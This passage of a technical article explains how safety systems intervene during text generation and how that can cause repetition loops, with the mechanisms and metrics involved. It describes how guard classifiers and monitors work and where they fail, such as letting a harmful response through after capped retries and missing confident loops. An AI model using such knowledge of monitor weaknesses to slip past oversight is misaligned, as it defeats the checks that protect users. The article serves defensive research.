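# Safety interventions during text generation and the risk of repetition loops

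## How a safety system can step into a response

A large language model writes its response in small pieces, so a safety system can act before the model finishes. It can stop the response, delete the latest words, change the odds of the next word, insert text, alter the model's internal calculations or block an action that the model has requested. A *mid-generation intervention* is any action by a safety system that changes a response, or the process producing it, before the response is complete. Its purpose is to keep harmful output from reaching anyone. After the intervention, the model may continue sensibly, or it may start repeating itself, write nonsense, break off or lose its usual character.

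In an example from *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, how to make a walkway slippery. The model warned that this could be dangerous, then began a numbered list of methods, starting with sprinkling water. One word into the next sentence, a guard model (a separate classifier that checks a response for safety while the model is still writing) flagged the text. The system deleted the last 40 tokens (words or word fragments). It then prompted the model for a short self-criticism, which began "Oh I'm sorry, I just realized", and inserted it in place of the deleted text. The model then continued the response, recommending ice melt, warning signs and anti-slip mats.

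The system holds the newest 40 tokens in a hidden buffer, so the user never saw the deleted passage. The user did see the apology, which referred to a "previous response" that was now partly missing.

### How a model produces each token

A language model conditions each new token on its context, which includes the text it has just written. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, notes that once generation starts, the user's prompt has no special status and is simply the first part of the sequence. An apology inserted by a safety system also becomes part of the context, like any other text.

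The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Current models have between 12 and more than 100 layers, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Each layer draws on earlier positions in the text and adds its result to a running total. These intermediate numbers are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the latest position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

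A formula called softmax converts logits into probabilities. For a token i with logit z_i, at a temperature T, it gives

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Krishnamurthy works through a toy case in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has three words. Logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" become probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10% at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the distribution and lifts "cat" to 86%, while a temperature of 2 flattens it and leaves "cat" at 50%. (The article prints 90% and 46% for these two cases, which the formula does not give.)

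A sampling rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, and Barolo describes the result as boring and repetitive. Drawing at random from the full distribution makes the text incoherent, because although each odd token is unlikely, there are so many of them that they turn up often.

Top-p sampling, a common compromise, draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p. In an example from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, five tokens have probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15%, 7% and 3%, and p is 0.8. The first two add up to only 75%, so top-p sampling keeps the third as well and discards the other two. If the first token had a probability of 88%, it would be the only candidate. When this happens to the repeated token in a loop, sampling can only pick that token again, so it can't end the loop.

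The software adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the cycle until the model produces an end-of-response token or the response reaches a length limit. Developers add the end token to training texts so that the model learns where to stop.

The software keeps a key-value cache, which stores two sets of numbers per layer for each past token, because recalculating them at each step would be slow. The model uses these numbers to generate later tokens. A safety system that deletes words from the text also has to rewind the cache to the point before those words, or the next token will still depend on them.

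Each token the model chooses affects all later ones, so a small change can have lasting effects. Krishnamurthy argues that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has no strong tendency to return to its earlier course after a deviation, so the text keeps drifting. The argument is about factual errors and is based on the model's structure, not on an experiment. But the same mechanism carries forward the effect of any token that a safety system adds or removes.

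### The points of intervention

A safety system has to detect a possible problem before it can intervene. It can do this with a guard model, which checks the text, or with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that runs probes during generation and can abort a request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, using about 1% more compute. Reading activations does not change them, so monitoring alone cannot damage the text.

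False alarms set off interventions in harmless responses. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) identifies two errors specific to judging an unfinished response: reacting to the beginning of a response that would have stayed safe, and reacting after the user has already seen the unsafe part. The guard in *SentGuard* (2026) checks each completed sentence while the model writes the next one into a hidden buffer. It caught 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences. Its false-positive rate was 7.41%, so about 7 in every 100 harmless responses would undergo whatever intervention follows.

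*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety interventions by whether they act on a model's input, internals or output. A more useful distinction for predicting damage is whether an intervention changes the context or the computation that turns the context into the next token.

| Intervention | Effect on the context | Effect on the computation |
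|---|---|---|
| Stopping | None, if the conversation ends there | None |
| Rolling back | Removes the latest tokens | Rewinds the cache to match |
| Reweighting or banning tokens | Indirect, through the tokens chosen | Changes the logits |
| Inserting text | Adds tokens the model did not choose | None directly |
| Changing activations | Indirect, through the tokens chosen | Changes the layers' intermediate results or the cache |
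| Blocking a tool call | Puts a notice where the tool's result would have been | None directly |

Anthropic already uses classifiers commercially that can stop a Claude response partway through. Its *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to reset the conversation before they continue. Developers can also arrange for another Claude model to take over. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, if the application streams the response as the model writes it, the second model continues from the partial text. Otherwise, the system discards the partial text and the second model starts from the beginning.

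A rollback returns the model to an earlier context. Random sampling may produce a different continuation on the second attempt, but greedy decoding produces the same tokens, and the guard flags them again. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a plain retry as a weak baseline and usually combine rollback with a second intervention. They also cap the number of attempts, at five in their main comparison, to prevent endless retries. If all the attempts fail, the system lets generation proceed, so a harmful response can still get through.

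Reweighting acts on the logits just before sampling. In contrastive decoding, one of the methods that Hu and colleagues test, the software runs a second, deliberately unsafe model on the same context and subtracts its logits:

new logit = main model's logit − α × unsafe model's logit

Tokens that the unsafe model favors become less likely, and α controls how much. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a related method, SafeDecoding, which compares the model with a small safety expert and boosts the tokens that the comparison marks as safe. In the extreme case, the software bans a token by setting its logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.

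A safety system can insert text as short as a fixed phrase. In the simplest version that Hu and colleagues tried, the system writes only the first words of an apology and the model completes it. The model's layers and logits work as before, but the model is now continuing a sentence that the safety system began.

Activation steering adds or adjusts a direction in the model's activations while it writes. The method in *BarrierSteer* (2026) learns from labeled examples which activations count as safe, then modifies activations during generation to keep them inside that region. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) instead proposes editing the cache once, after the model has processed the prompt, on the grounds that the effects of steering at every step can amplify across layers and over time and become unstable. This argument supports the paper's own method, but there is a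 real difference between a single change and one that the software applies again at each token.

The last kind of intervention applies to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools, for instance to run a command or edit a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each tool call before it runs, looking for destructive actions such as mass deletion of files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on several paid plans from August 14, 2026. When the classifier blocks a call, the model's next step depends on what the harness, the software that runs the agent's tool calls, writes into the context.

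### Four bad outcomes

Researchers have published much less about side effects than about safety gains. Si and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on methods that need no retraining. The goal in 22 of them was to reduce unsafe output or resist jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), and the papers rarely analyzed side effects. Four kinds of damage need separate names. The examples below are invented and continue the walkway case.

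- In a repetition loop, the same span of text appears many times in a row: "Put down a mat. Put down a mat. Put down a mat. Put down a mat."
- Incoherent text no longer makes sense as language: "Put the mat of which seventeen, therefore salt surface the."
- An early ending breaks off before the answer is complete: "To clear the ice safely, first spread"
- In persona drift, the text stays fluent but the model leaves its trained assistant character: "I have walked this path for ninety winters, and nobody ever salted it for me." In persona collapse no stable character remains, often with broken text as well: "I am the path, I am the user, who is asking, I am the path."

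The first three are forms of degeneration, a collapse in text quality. They can occur together, and a loop may continue until the response reaches its length limit and ends early.

An ordinary refusal, such as "I can't help make a walkway slippery, but I can explain how to clear ice from one", is coherent, stays in character and ends where it should. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes these refusals, which the model writes as normal text, from responses that a classifier has cut off. A cut-off response can stop mid-sentence and look just like one the model ended early, but it is labelled with the stop reason "refusal". Anyone counting early endings should check for that label first, because a deliberate cut is not evidence about the state of the model.

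### When an intervention can start a loop

A repetition loop requires a model to keep writing with its own earlier words in the context, so a safety system that ends the conversation prevents the loop from forming or continuing. A little more text may appear after the stop is triggered, because some serving software finishes the step it has already scheduled. Khatri expects vLLM, one such program, to produce at least one extra token, and a few under heavy load, which is far too little text for a loop.

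A user may still receive one refusal after another, which Anthropic warns will happen if a developer continues the conversation without resetting it. The repetition then comes from outside the model, because each new request contains the material that caused the first refusal and the system declines it again.

A safety system can also hand a response over to a second model. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes retries in which the second model continues from where the first one stopped, so it builds on text it did not write. For assessing the risk of loops, this kind of handover belongs with the interventions that let writing continue.

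Such interventions can encourage repetition in several ways. In a separate explanation of loops, Raschka points out that every generated token becomes part of the context, so a repeated phrase may make another copy more likely. This effect is called self-reinforcement. Inserting the same sentence more than once creates repetition directly. Banning tokens can remove the words the model would have used to move on to something else. Steering at every step can keep pushing the model toward the same few words.

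Hu and colleagues print one response that met the first of these conditions. A user had asked how to find out where a girl he liked lived. The guard flagged the answer three times, and each time the system rolled back and inserted a new apology with the same opening words, including "I just realized". After each apology the model started its numbered list again, and each new list began with the advice to ask or talk to her directly. The model completed its fourth list and ended with a sentence about mutual respect, without falling into a loop.

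## Why repetition starts and when it cannot stop

Researchers studied repetition loops years before safety systems began to act on half-written responses. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model, the opening words of web pages and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens each. They counted a text as looping if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the texts looped, compared with 0.28% of the human originals.

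Beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and keeps the most probable one, looped in 28.94% of cases. Given an invented news item about English-speaking unicorns, it mentioned the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México and then repeated the name over and over. Sampling from the model's full probability distribution looped in only 0.22% of cases but produced gibberish. Top-p sampling, which the paper introduced, looped in 0.36% of cases at a threshold of 0.95 and produced readable text.

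The text a model rates as most probable is surprisingly bad. Holtzman and colleagues found that human writing often uses less likely words, and they suggested that people avoid stating the obvious. They also observed self-reinforcement, in which each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely. It occurred in the vast majority of the phrases they tried, whatever their length, and even in phrases made of random tokens.

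### Self-reinforcement

Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022). They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, pasted a sentence into its context up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in every copy. In "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for example, they compared the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first. They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

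One earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens in all three sets. The probabilities then rose with each further copy until they levelled off. They rose faster and higher for sentences that were likely to begin with. This helps explain why greedy decoding is so prone to loops, since it fills the context with the model's most likely sentences.

Only about 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia texts repeated the one before, so the model can't have learned to repeat sentences simply by imitating people. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learns a shortcut, copying what came after an earlier passage when the recent words match that passage.

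The researchers supplied the copies themselves, so the experiment shows what happens after a repetition but not why a model first repeats a sentence. It also used a small model with narrow training. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) later ran a similar test, extended to 200 copies, on eleven newer models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. Self-reinforcement appeared in every model. By the end, the typical token in a repeated sentence had a probability of about 99.8% in the model with the weakest effect and more than 99.9999% in the one with the strongest.

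### Copying circuits and training data

Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, have found components that do this kind of copying. Each layer contains many attention heads, which select earlier positions in the text and draw on them. One type, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the recent tokens and raises the probability of whatever followed them. After "Put down a mat. Put down a", it makes "mat" more likely.

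*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) recounts earlier findings that induction heads emerge abruptly early in training, and that removing them destroys most of a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Copying is therefore useful, and a developer can't just remove it. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one theory that loops arise when induction heads dominate the output logits and outweigh the other heads, and repetition neurons then amplify the signal.

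Induction heads do the copying in a loop, but they are also active when a model correctly repeats a name or follows a format. Their activity alone therefore doesn't explain why copying sometimes turns into a loop.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, looked for the cause of repetition in the training data. Their main measure, rep-2, is the share of a text's two-word sequences that duplicate another in it. They sorted each of five text collections by this measure, cut it into six parts and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text and amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

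This correlation could have other causes, because repetitive documents may differ from the rest in subject or style. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a model on the full Wikipedia collection and hid a random 60% of the repeated phrases from its attention during training, so it had less opportunity to learn to predict words by copying. Rep-2 in the generated text fell from 47.05% to 9.78%, compared with 3.56% in human text. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered it only to 38.33%. Results on legal documents and web pages were similar.

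This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the proposed explanations, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and kept a control. The treatment also made the model worse at predicting real text, probably because ordinary writing returns to its subject and copying earlier words helps a model predict it. When Li and colleagues hid earlier mentions of words tied to a text's subject, such as "generals" in an article about military uniforms, the model's predictions of later mentions became noticeably less confident.

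Li and colleagues also argue that self-reinforcement is a by-product of learning from repetitive text rather than a separate cause. Xu and colleagues had proposed countering self-reinforcement by training the model on artificially repeated sentences and penalizing it for continuing them. When Li and colleagues tested this remedy, it lowered rep-2, which counts every repeated word pair, only from 47.05% to 44.24%. The comparison is a little unfair because the remedy targets whole sentences. But models trained with the repeated phrases hidden also stopped falling into endless loops, as the argument predicts.

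The accounts based on circuits and on data are compatible. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, cites research by Aoyama and Wilcox in which the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determined whether induction heads formed. On this view, the model learns to copy from repetitive text, and its induction heads do the copying.

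Newer models loop less in ordinary use, and their training data may be part of the reason. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, rep-2 in its output fell from 47.79% to 15.08%. Fine-tuning on instructions built from more repetitive Wikipedia text raised it to 54.10%. The two sets also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the hiding experiment. In another family of models, repetition also fell with model size, sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and more slowly after that, but the 66-billion-parameter version still repeated itself a great deal.

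### Loops when the next step is hard

Training explains why a model can loop, but not why the same model loops in one response and not in another. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, propose that a model falls back on repetition when it is uncertain how to continue. They tested this by asking for more facts than exist. For example, one prompt began a list of "25 colors" in the Olympic rings, which have five.

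Under greedy decoding, the models almost always gave correct answers first, then invented ones, and then repeated earlier answers. Weak models started repeating sooner, while larger or longer-trained models invented more. The pattern persisted when the prompt no longer asked for a set number of answers. In Pythia, a family of open research models, the average number of repeated answers per list fell from 16.4 in smaller models to 9.7 in larger ones, while the average number of invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

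Ivgi and colleagues counted any second mention of a fact as a repetition, so their figures include lists that returned to an old answer without getting stuck. Raising the temperature reduced repetition but did not give the models the missing knowledge, and they produced more false answers and fewer correct ones. Anyone who judges a safety intervention only by how often the model loops could mistake such a result for an improvement.

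Ivgi and colleagues offer a possible explanation for how uncertainty could lead to loops in which the model is almost certain of each token. The model is uncertain about the task, but once it has switched to repeating itself, the next token is easy to predict.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, have made repetition loops a prominent problem again. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open reasoning models problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. If OpenThinker3-1.5B had learned perfectly from QwQ-32B,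 it should have looped no more often. Pipis and colleagues therefore conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on harder problems, on 51% of attempts at the hardest and 13% at the easiest. In one response, it kept restating how to sort the letters of a two-letter word and never moved on. The researchers gave its teacher model the text up to just before it got stuck, and the teacher made progress without looping. This is a single case, but it shows that the same context can lead one model to loop but not another.

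Pipis and colleagues explain such loops with a calculation. Suppose the training examples take a productive next step 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. Only one of five possible productive steps is right in any given case, but the student can't distinguish it from the others, so it spreads the 70% evenly over all five, giving each 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the single most likely action, so greedy decoding picks it every time.

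The researchers recreated this situation in a maze-like puzzle and trained a small model on it from scratch. With greedy decoding, the model went back and forth between the start and the first junction and reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%.

Loops also arose for another reason in a version of the puzzle where the training examples took a random branch at each visit to the junction. The trained model gave slightly too much probability to some branches, and its errors tended to persist. Its most probable branch stayed the same on 80.46% of consecutive visits. The second most probable stayed the same on 60.29%, even though greedy decoding never took that branch, so the model wasn't merely copying its own earlier moves.

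The puzzle also supports the idea that self-reinforcement comes from training data. When one training example in a thousand was only a loop, the probability of going back rose toward 100% as the model repeated the loop. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

A higher temperature made loops rarer but did not fix the errors in learning, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. In a version of the harder puzzle whose examples sometimes tried wrong branches, the model still took an average of 67.4 steps at a temperature of 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

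### Different mechanisms behind the same text

Two loops can look identical and still work differently inside the model. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) had a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model greedily continue the openings of 16,000 human sentences. About 82% led to loops. For each loop, they built a second prompt containing only the looping text, written twice. The model produced exactly the same repeated words from both kinds of prompt.

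With the natural openings, the model's confidence was high from the first cycle, and many attention heads each contributed a little to the repetition. With the copied text, its confidence started low and rose rapidly around the second cycle. A few heads contributed most of the repetition in this case, while some others counteracted it. Selection may explain part of the early difference in confidence, because the researchers kept only natural openings known to cause loops.

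Some copying heads were active in both cases. After a natural opening, they switched on abruptly once the context contained about two cycles. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a loop can begin through another mechanism and then also activate the copying heads once there is something to copy.

The two kinds of loop also responded differently to top-p sampling. When the context already contained several copies of a text, the model tended to keep repeating it word for word, even at high thresholds. Loops that began from natural openings changed their wording more and sometimes turned into other loops. A remedy that works on one kind may therefore fail on the other, and testing only with artificially repeated prompts could mislead researchers about loops that arise on their own.

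In a September 2026 census, Vera Zúñiga examines how much the training data can explain repetition in 17 models trained by other people. The test is very small. A model receives two random tokens and produces the most likely next token. The software then drops the older of the two input tokens, adds the new one, and repeats the process. The census counts how often, from 96 random starts, a model ends up producing a single token forever.

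Models trained on the same text, a large public collection called the Pile, got stuck at very different rates. Pythia-160M got stuck from 43.2% of the starts and GPT-Neo-125M from 5.2%, though both are transformers of similar size from the same laboratory. A Mamba model, which has a different architecture, got stuck from 1% of the starts, compared with 45.8% for a Pythia model of similar size. Most of the Pythia and GPT-Neo models tended to arrive at the same token, a line break, but the Pythia models then kept repeating it while the GPT-Neo models went on to other tokens.

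The same data and size therefore don't guarantee the same behavior. Something else in the design or training must matter, but the census doesn't identify it. The census also can't overturn the experiment by Li and colleagues, who changed the training itself. Its two-token test is very different from a real conversation. In four of six models, the effect vanished once the model had 16 tokens of context, and a nine-token prefix was enough to change a model's classification.

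The census also compared two versions of a Pythia model, one trained on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. The results were almost the same, at 45.8% and 42.7%. This is weak evidence about the effect of repetitive data, because the model trained on the smaller collection went through it about one and a half times and so was trained on much of the text twice.

The proposed causes seem more like parts of one process than competing explanations. Training on text that returns to its subject teaches a model to copy, and induction heads do the copying. A hard or impossible next step, or text that is already repetitive, can then trigger the copying. How much each part contributes in a given model is unknown, and nearly all the detailed experiments used small open models. Someone who adds a safety system to a finished model can't change its training, but they can influence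 the triggers and what happens after a loop has begun.

### How long a loop survives

Chen and Wang calculate the chance that a model gets out of a loop, and do not address why loops begin. They start from the premise that a loop is completely predictable while it continues. If the model has written "Put down a mat." five times, each step of the sixth copy has only one possible context. The probability of continuing the loop at that step is therefore fixed for any given sampling rule, and a researcher can find it without waiting for the model to loop.

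For a repeated span of L tokens, the probability of completing one more copy is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

Q = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_L

The value of Q usually changes as copies build up, mostly upward because of self-reinforcement. If the context already holds k copies, the probability that the loop survives at least m more is

Q_k × Q_(k+1) × … × Q_(k+m−1)

Chen and Wang checked the formula by simulation. It predicted a survival rate of 78.6% in a case where actual sampling gave 78.9%.

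If a model samples from its full distribution and each token in a repeated 10-token span has a probability of 0.999, the chance of one more copy is 0.999^10, or about 99%. The chance of another 100 copies, which take 1,000 tokens, is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the probabilities stayed at this level, the loop would last about 99 more copies on average.

Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 removes the model's 0.1% chance of leaving the loop at each step. The loop token alone has more than 90% of the probability, so the sampling rule discards every other token. The model will continue the loop with certainty for as long as the loop token's probability stays above 90%.

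### When the sampling rule removes the exit

Chen and Wang call this a lock. With a top-p threshold above one half, a position in the loop locks exactly when the loop token's probability reaches the threshold. The threshold must be above one half because otherwise a token's probability could reach it without that token being the most likely.

A copy is locked only if every position in it is locked, so a single unlocked position makes it possible to escape the loop. Suppose that nine of the ten tokens are locked and the tenth has a probability of 0.85. The most likely alternative has 0.06, and many unlikely tokens share the rest. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps the top two, whose probabilities total 0.91, and rescales them to add up to one. The loop token then has a probability of 0.85 / 0.91, or 93.4%, so the chance of 100 more copies is 0.934^100, or about 0.1%.

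Other sampling rules lock at different points:

- Greedy decoding locks a position as soon as the loop token is the likeliest one, even if its probability is only 0.4.
- Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the likeliest token's. With a fraction of 0.1, a position locks when the strongest alternative has less than a tenth of the loop token's probability.
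- Sampling from the full distribution never locks, because every token keeps some probability, however small.

The effect of temperature depends on the order in which the software applies its settings. By default, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, discards tokens first and applies the temperature afterward. Temperature then has no effect on whether a given position locks, because rescaling a single remaining candidate changes nothing. The transformers library applies the temperature first, so a temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities and makes locks easier. With top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7, a loop token is sure to lock once its original probability reaches 0.823. A temperature above 1 makes locks harder. At 1.5, a lock is possible only if the original probability is at least 0.964.

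To see how often real models reach these thresholds, Chen and Wang repeated 150 text units up to 200 times in the context of each of eleven models. The units were English and Chinese encyclopedia sentences and some handwritten lines of dialogue, lists and code. They counted a unit as locked if every position in it stayed locked through the last ten copies they measured. No unit locked when they sampled from the full distribution. The table gives the results for top-p sampling at 0.9, with and without a lower temperature applied first. The last column shows the average chance that a loop with three copies already in the context would survive to the end of the test under top-p 0.9.

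| Model | Locked, top-p 0.9 | Locked, temperature 0.7 then top-p 0.9 | Chance of surviving from three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 99% | 35% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99% | 99% | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 100% | 70% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 88% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 100% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 11% |
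| Gemma-2-2B | 71% | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95% | 96% | 0.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99% | 100% | 47% |

The share of locked units, 71% to 100%, does not measure how often loops lock on their own, because the researchers had forced the model to repeat the text, often far past the point where it would have stopped by itself. Gemma-2-9B eventually locked on 95% of the units, but a loop that began with three copies had only about a 0.1% chance of lasting long enough to lock. In Qwen3-8B the chance was 70%. Under top-p sampling, a model almost never escapes a loop that has run that long, but the chance of a new loop lasting that long depends heavily on the model.

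These averages may understate the risk of repetition loops in practice, because most of the test units were sentences from an encyclopedia. Xu and colleagues found that sentences with a higher initial probability reinforce themselves more strongly, and a model tends to assign higher probability to its own sentences than to encyclopedia sentences.

### Loops that last without a lock

A loop can ruin a response without being locked. Chen and Wang had Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B each write 360 responses in structured text, such as tables, lists and JSON (a common data format), with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At a temperature of 0.6 and with no truncation, an exit existed at every step, but 53 of the Qwen responses and 40 of the Llama responses still looped until they hit the limit. With the samplers that the models' developers recommend, which do truncate, the numbers were 59 and 54. Truncation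 somewhat increased the number of these loops, but most would have filled the response without it.

The low temperature accounts for much of this. If a loop token has a probability of 99% and there is one serious alternative, a temperature of 0.6 raises that probability to about 99.95%, which makes leaving the loop at that step roughly 20 times less likely. At a temperature of 1, still without truncation, the number of responses that looped to the limit fell to 24 for Qwen and 0 for Llama. But Llama also produced fewer of the requested items, 46.7% on average, down from 66.1% with the recommended settings.

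Self-reinforcement can make a loop very unlikely to end even when the model can still leave it. After 200 copies, the typical chance of leaving during the next copy, with the full distribution available, was about 10% in Llama-3.2-3B and about 1 in 6,300 in Qwen3-8B. At Qwen3-8B's rate, a loop of 20-token sentences would run for more than 100,000 tokens on average, which for a user with a limited response length is no different from a loop that cannot stop.

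The type of text also matters. With the recommended settings, 21% of Qwen3-4B's structured responses contained a loop, and none of its prose responses did. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 16% and 7%. Larger models also seem to loop less. On a mixed set of prompts, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 4.5% of its responses, compared with 15.6% for the 4-billion-parameter one.

### What an intervention can change

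None of these experiments tested a safety system, but they show that an intervention can start a loop, strengthen an existing one or keep one from ending. It can do one of these without doing the others, so anyone designing or evaluating an intervention has to check for all three.

An intervention could start a loop by supplying text to copy. Mahaut and Franzon saw the copying heads switch on when the context held about two cycles, and a system that inserts the same apology twice supplies that many. An intervention could also start a loop by making the next step hard. If a system bans the words an answer needs, the model may have nothing left to write except repetitions, like the model that had to name 25 Olympic colors. Forcing a reasoning model to continue after it has tried to finish may have a similar effect. These are inferences from tests without any safety system, and a model may well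 continue normally, as one did after three similar apologies in the response printed by Hu and colleagues.

How strongly a repetition loop persists after a pause depends on what the context contains when the model resumes. If a system pauses a response after a sentence has appeared ten times and then lets it continue, those ten copies still make another repetition highly likely. Deleting nine of them first would make it easier for the model to leave the loop. Lowering the temperature after an alarm raises the probability of whichever token is already most likely, even when that token continues a loop.

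A safety filter can remove the exit from a loop without changing the repeated text. In the earlier example, the loop token at one position had a probability of 0.85 and its best alternative had 0.06, which gave the loop only a 0.1% chance of surviving 100 more copies. If a safety filter bans that alternative before top-p sampling, the remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.94, and the loop token's share rises to 0.85 / 0.94, or 90.4%. This is above the threshold of 0.9, so the position locks. The other nine positions were already locked, so a loop that would almost certainly have ended soon now continues for as long as the probabilities hold.

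Banning a token inside the loop would instead break it at once, although the model might then fall into a different loop. Repetition penalties, which lower the scores of tokens the model has already used, can also let the model leave the loop if they are strong enough. When a filter bans a token that would have led out of the loop, it prolongs repetition that it didn't start, so a test that only counts how many responses contain a loop could miss the effect. The test would also have to record how long each loop lasts.

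## Measuring whether an intervention damaged the text

To tell whether a safety intervention damages text, a researcher needs a way to measure damage and a fair estimate of what the model would have written without it. Each of the usual measures responds to a different kind of damage, and scores on some improve when the text gets worse.

### Repeated phrases

The simplest measures count repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. Li and colleagues define rep-n for a text of L tokens as

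rep-n = 1 − (number of distinct n-grams) / (L − n + 1)

where L − n + 1 is the total number of n-grams. "The cat sat" written three times has nine words and therefore seven three-word sequences. Only three of them are distinct: "the cat sat", "cat sat the" and "sat the cat". Rep-3 is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57.

Distinct-n is the share of n-grams that are distinct. For a single text it equals 1 − rep-n, which is 0.43 in this example. If researchers pool the n-grams of many responses before calculating distinct-n, it also depends on how similar the responses are to each other. A safety system that inserts the same apology into every response lowers pooled distinct-n even if no response repeats itself.

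Rep-n doesn't measure where repetitions occur. A contract that uses one clause in ten places can score as high as a response that gets stuck in a loop near its end. The score also tends to rise with length, because long texts reuse common phrases, and a response that breaks off after one sentence scores close to zero. Researchers should therefore compare texts of equal length. Li and colleagues also report rep-w, the share of words that already appear among the previous 16 or so words, which detects nearby repetition.

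An increase in loops can be hard to detect from an average. Suppose rep-3 is 0.04 in ordinary responses and 0.95 in looping ones. If the share of looping responses rises from 2% to 5%, the average rises only from about 0.06 to 0.09. Slightly more repetitive wording in every response, which readers might not notice, could produce the same change.

### Why a loop can have low perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the token at position t a probability p_t, the perplexity of a text of L tokens is

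perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ log p_t)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Repetition loops lower perplexity because the model assigns a very high probability to each repeated token. Low perplexity is therefore an unreliable sign of fluent text, although it is often used as one.

In the GPT-2 experiment by Holtzman and colleagues, human text had a perplexity of 12.38. Greedy text, most of which looped, had a perplexity of 1.50, and text sampled from the full distribution, which was gibberish, had a perplexity of 22.73. They therefore argue that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text rather than as low as possible.

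A loop can have this effect even if it fills only part of the response. If a model writes 500 tokens at the human perplexity level of 12.38 and then 2,500 tokens in a loop, each with a probability of 0.999, the perplexity of the whole response is about 1.5. An intervention that causes loops in some responses and gibberish in others could leave the average perplexity unchanged.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), the longest stretch of above-average confidence in one set of wrong, looping answers was 7,522 tokens, compared with 124 in the correct answers. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that uncertain words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent just before some loops, and that uncertainty fell toward zero once the loop began. A monitor that detects only uncertainty would therefore stop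 raising alarms once the loop began. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) used artificial data to test a monitor based on token probabilities. The monitor caught 42% of confident loops and raised false alarms on 63% of healthy texts.

Perplexity is still useful if researchers check for both increases and decreases. When an intervention alters a model's activations, they should score the text with the unaltered model, because the altered one may assign a high probability to its own broken text.

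### Coherence scores and incomplete responses

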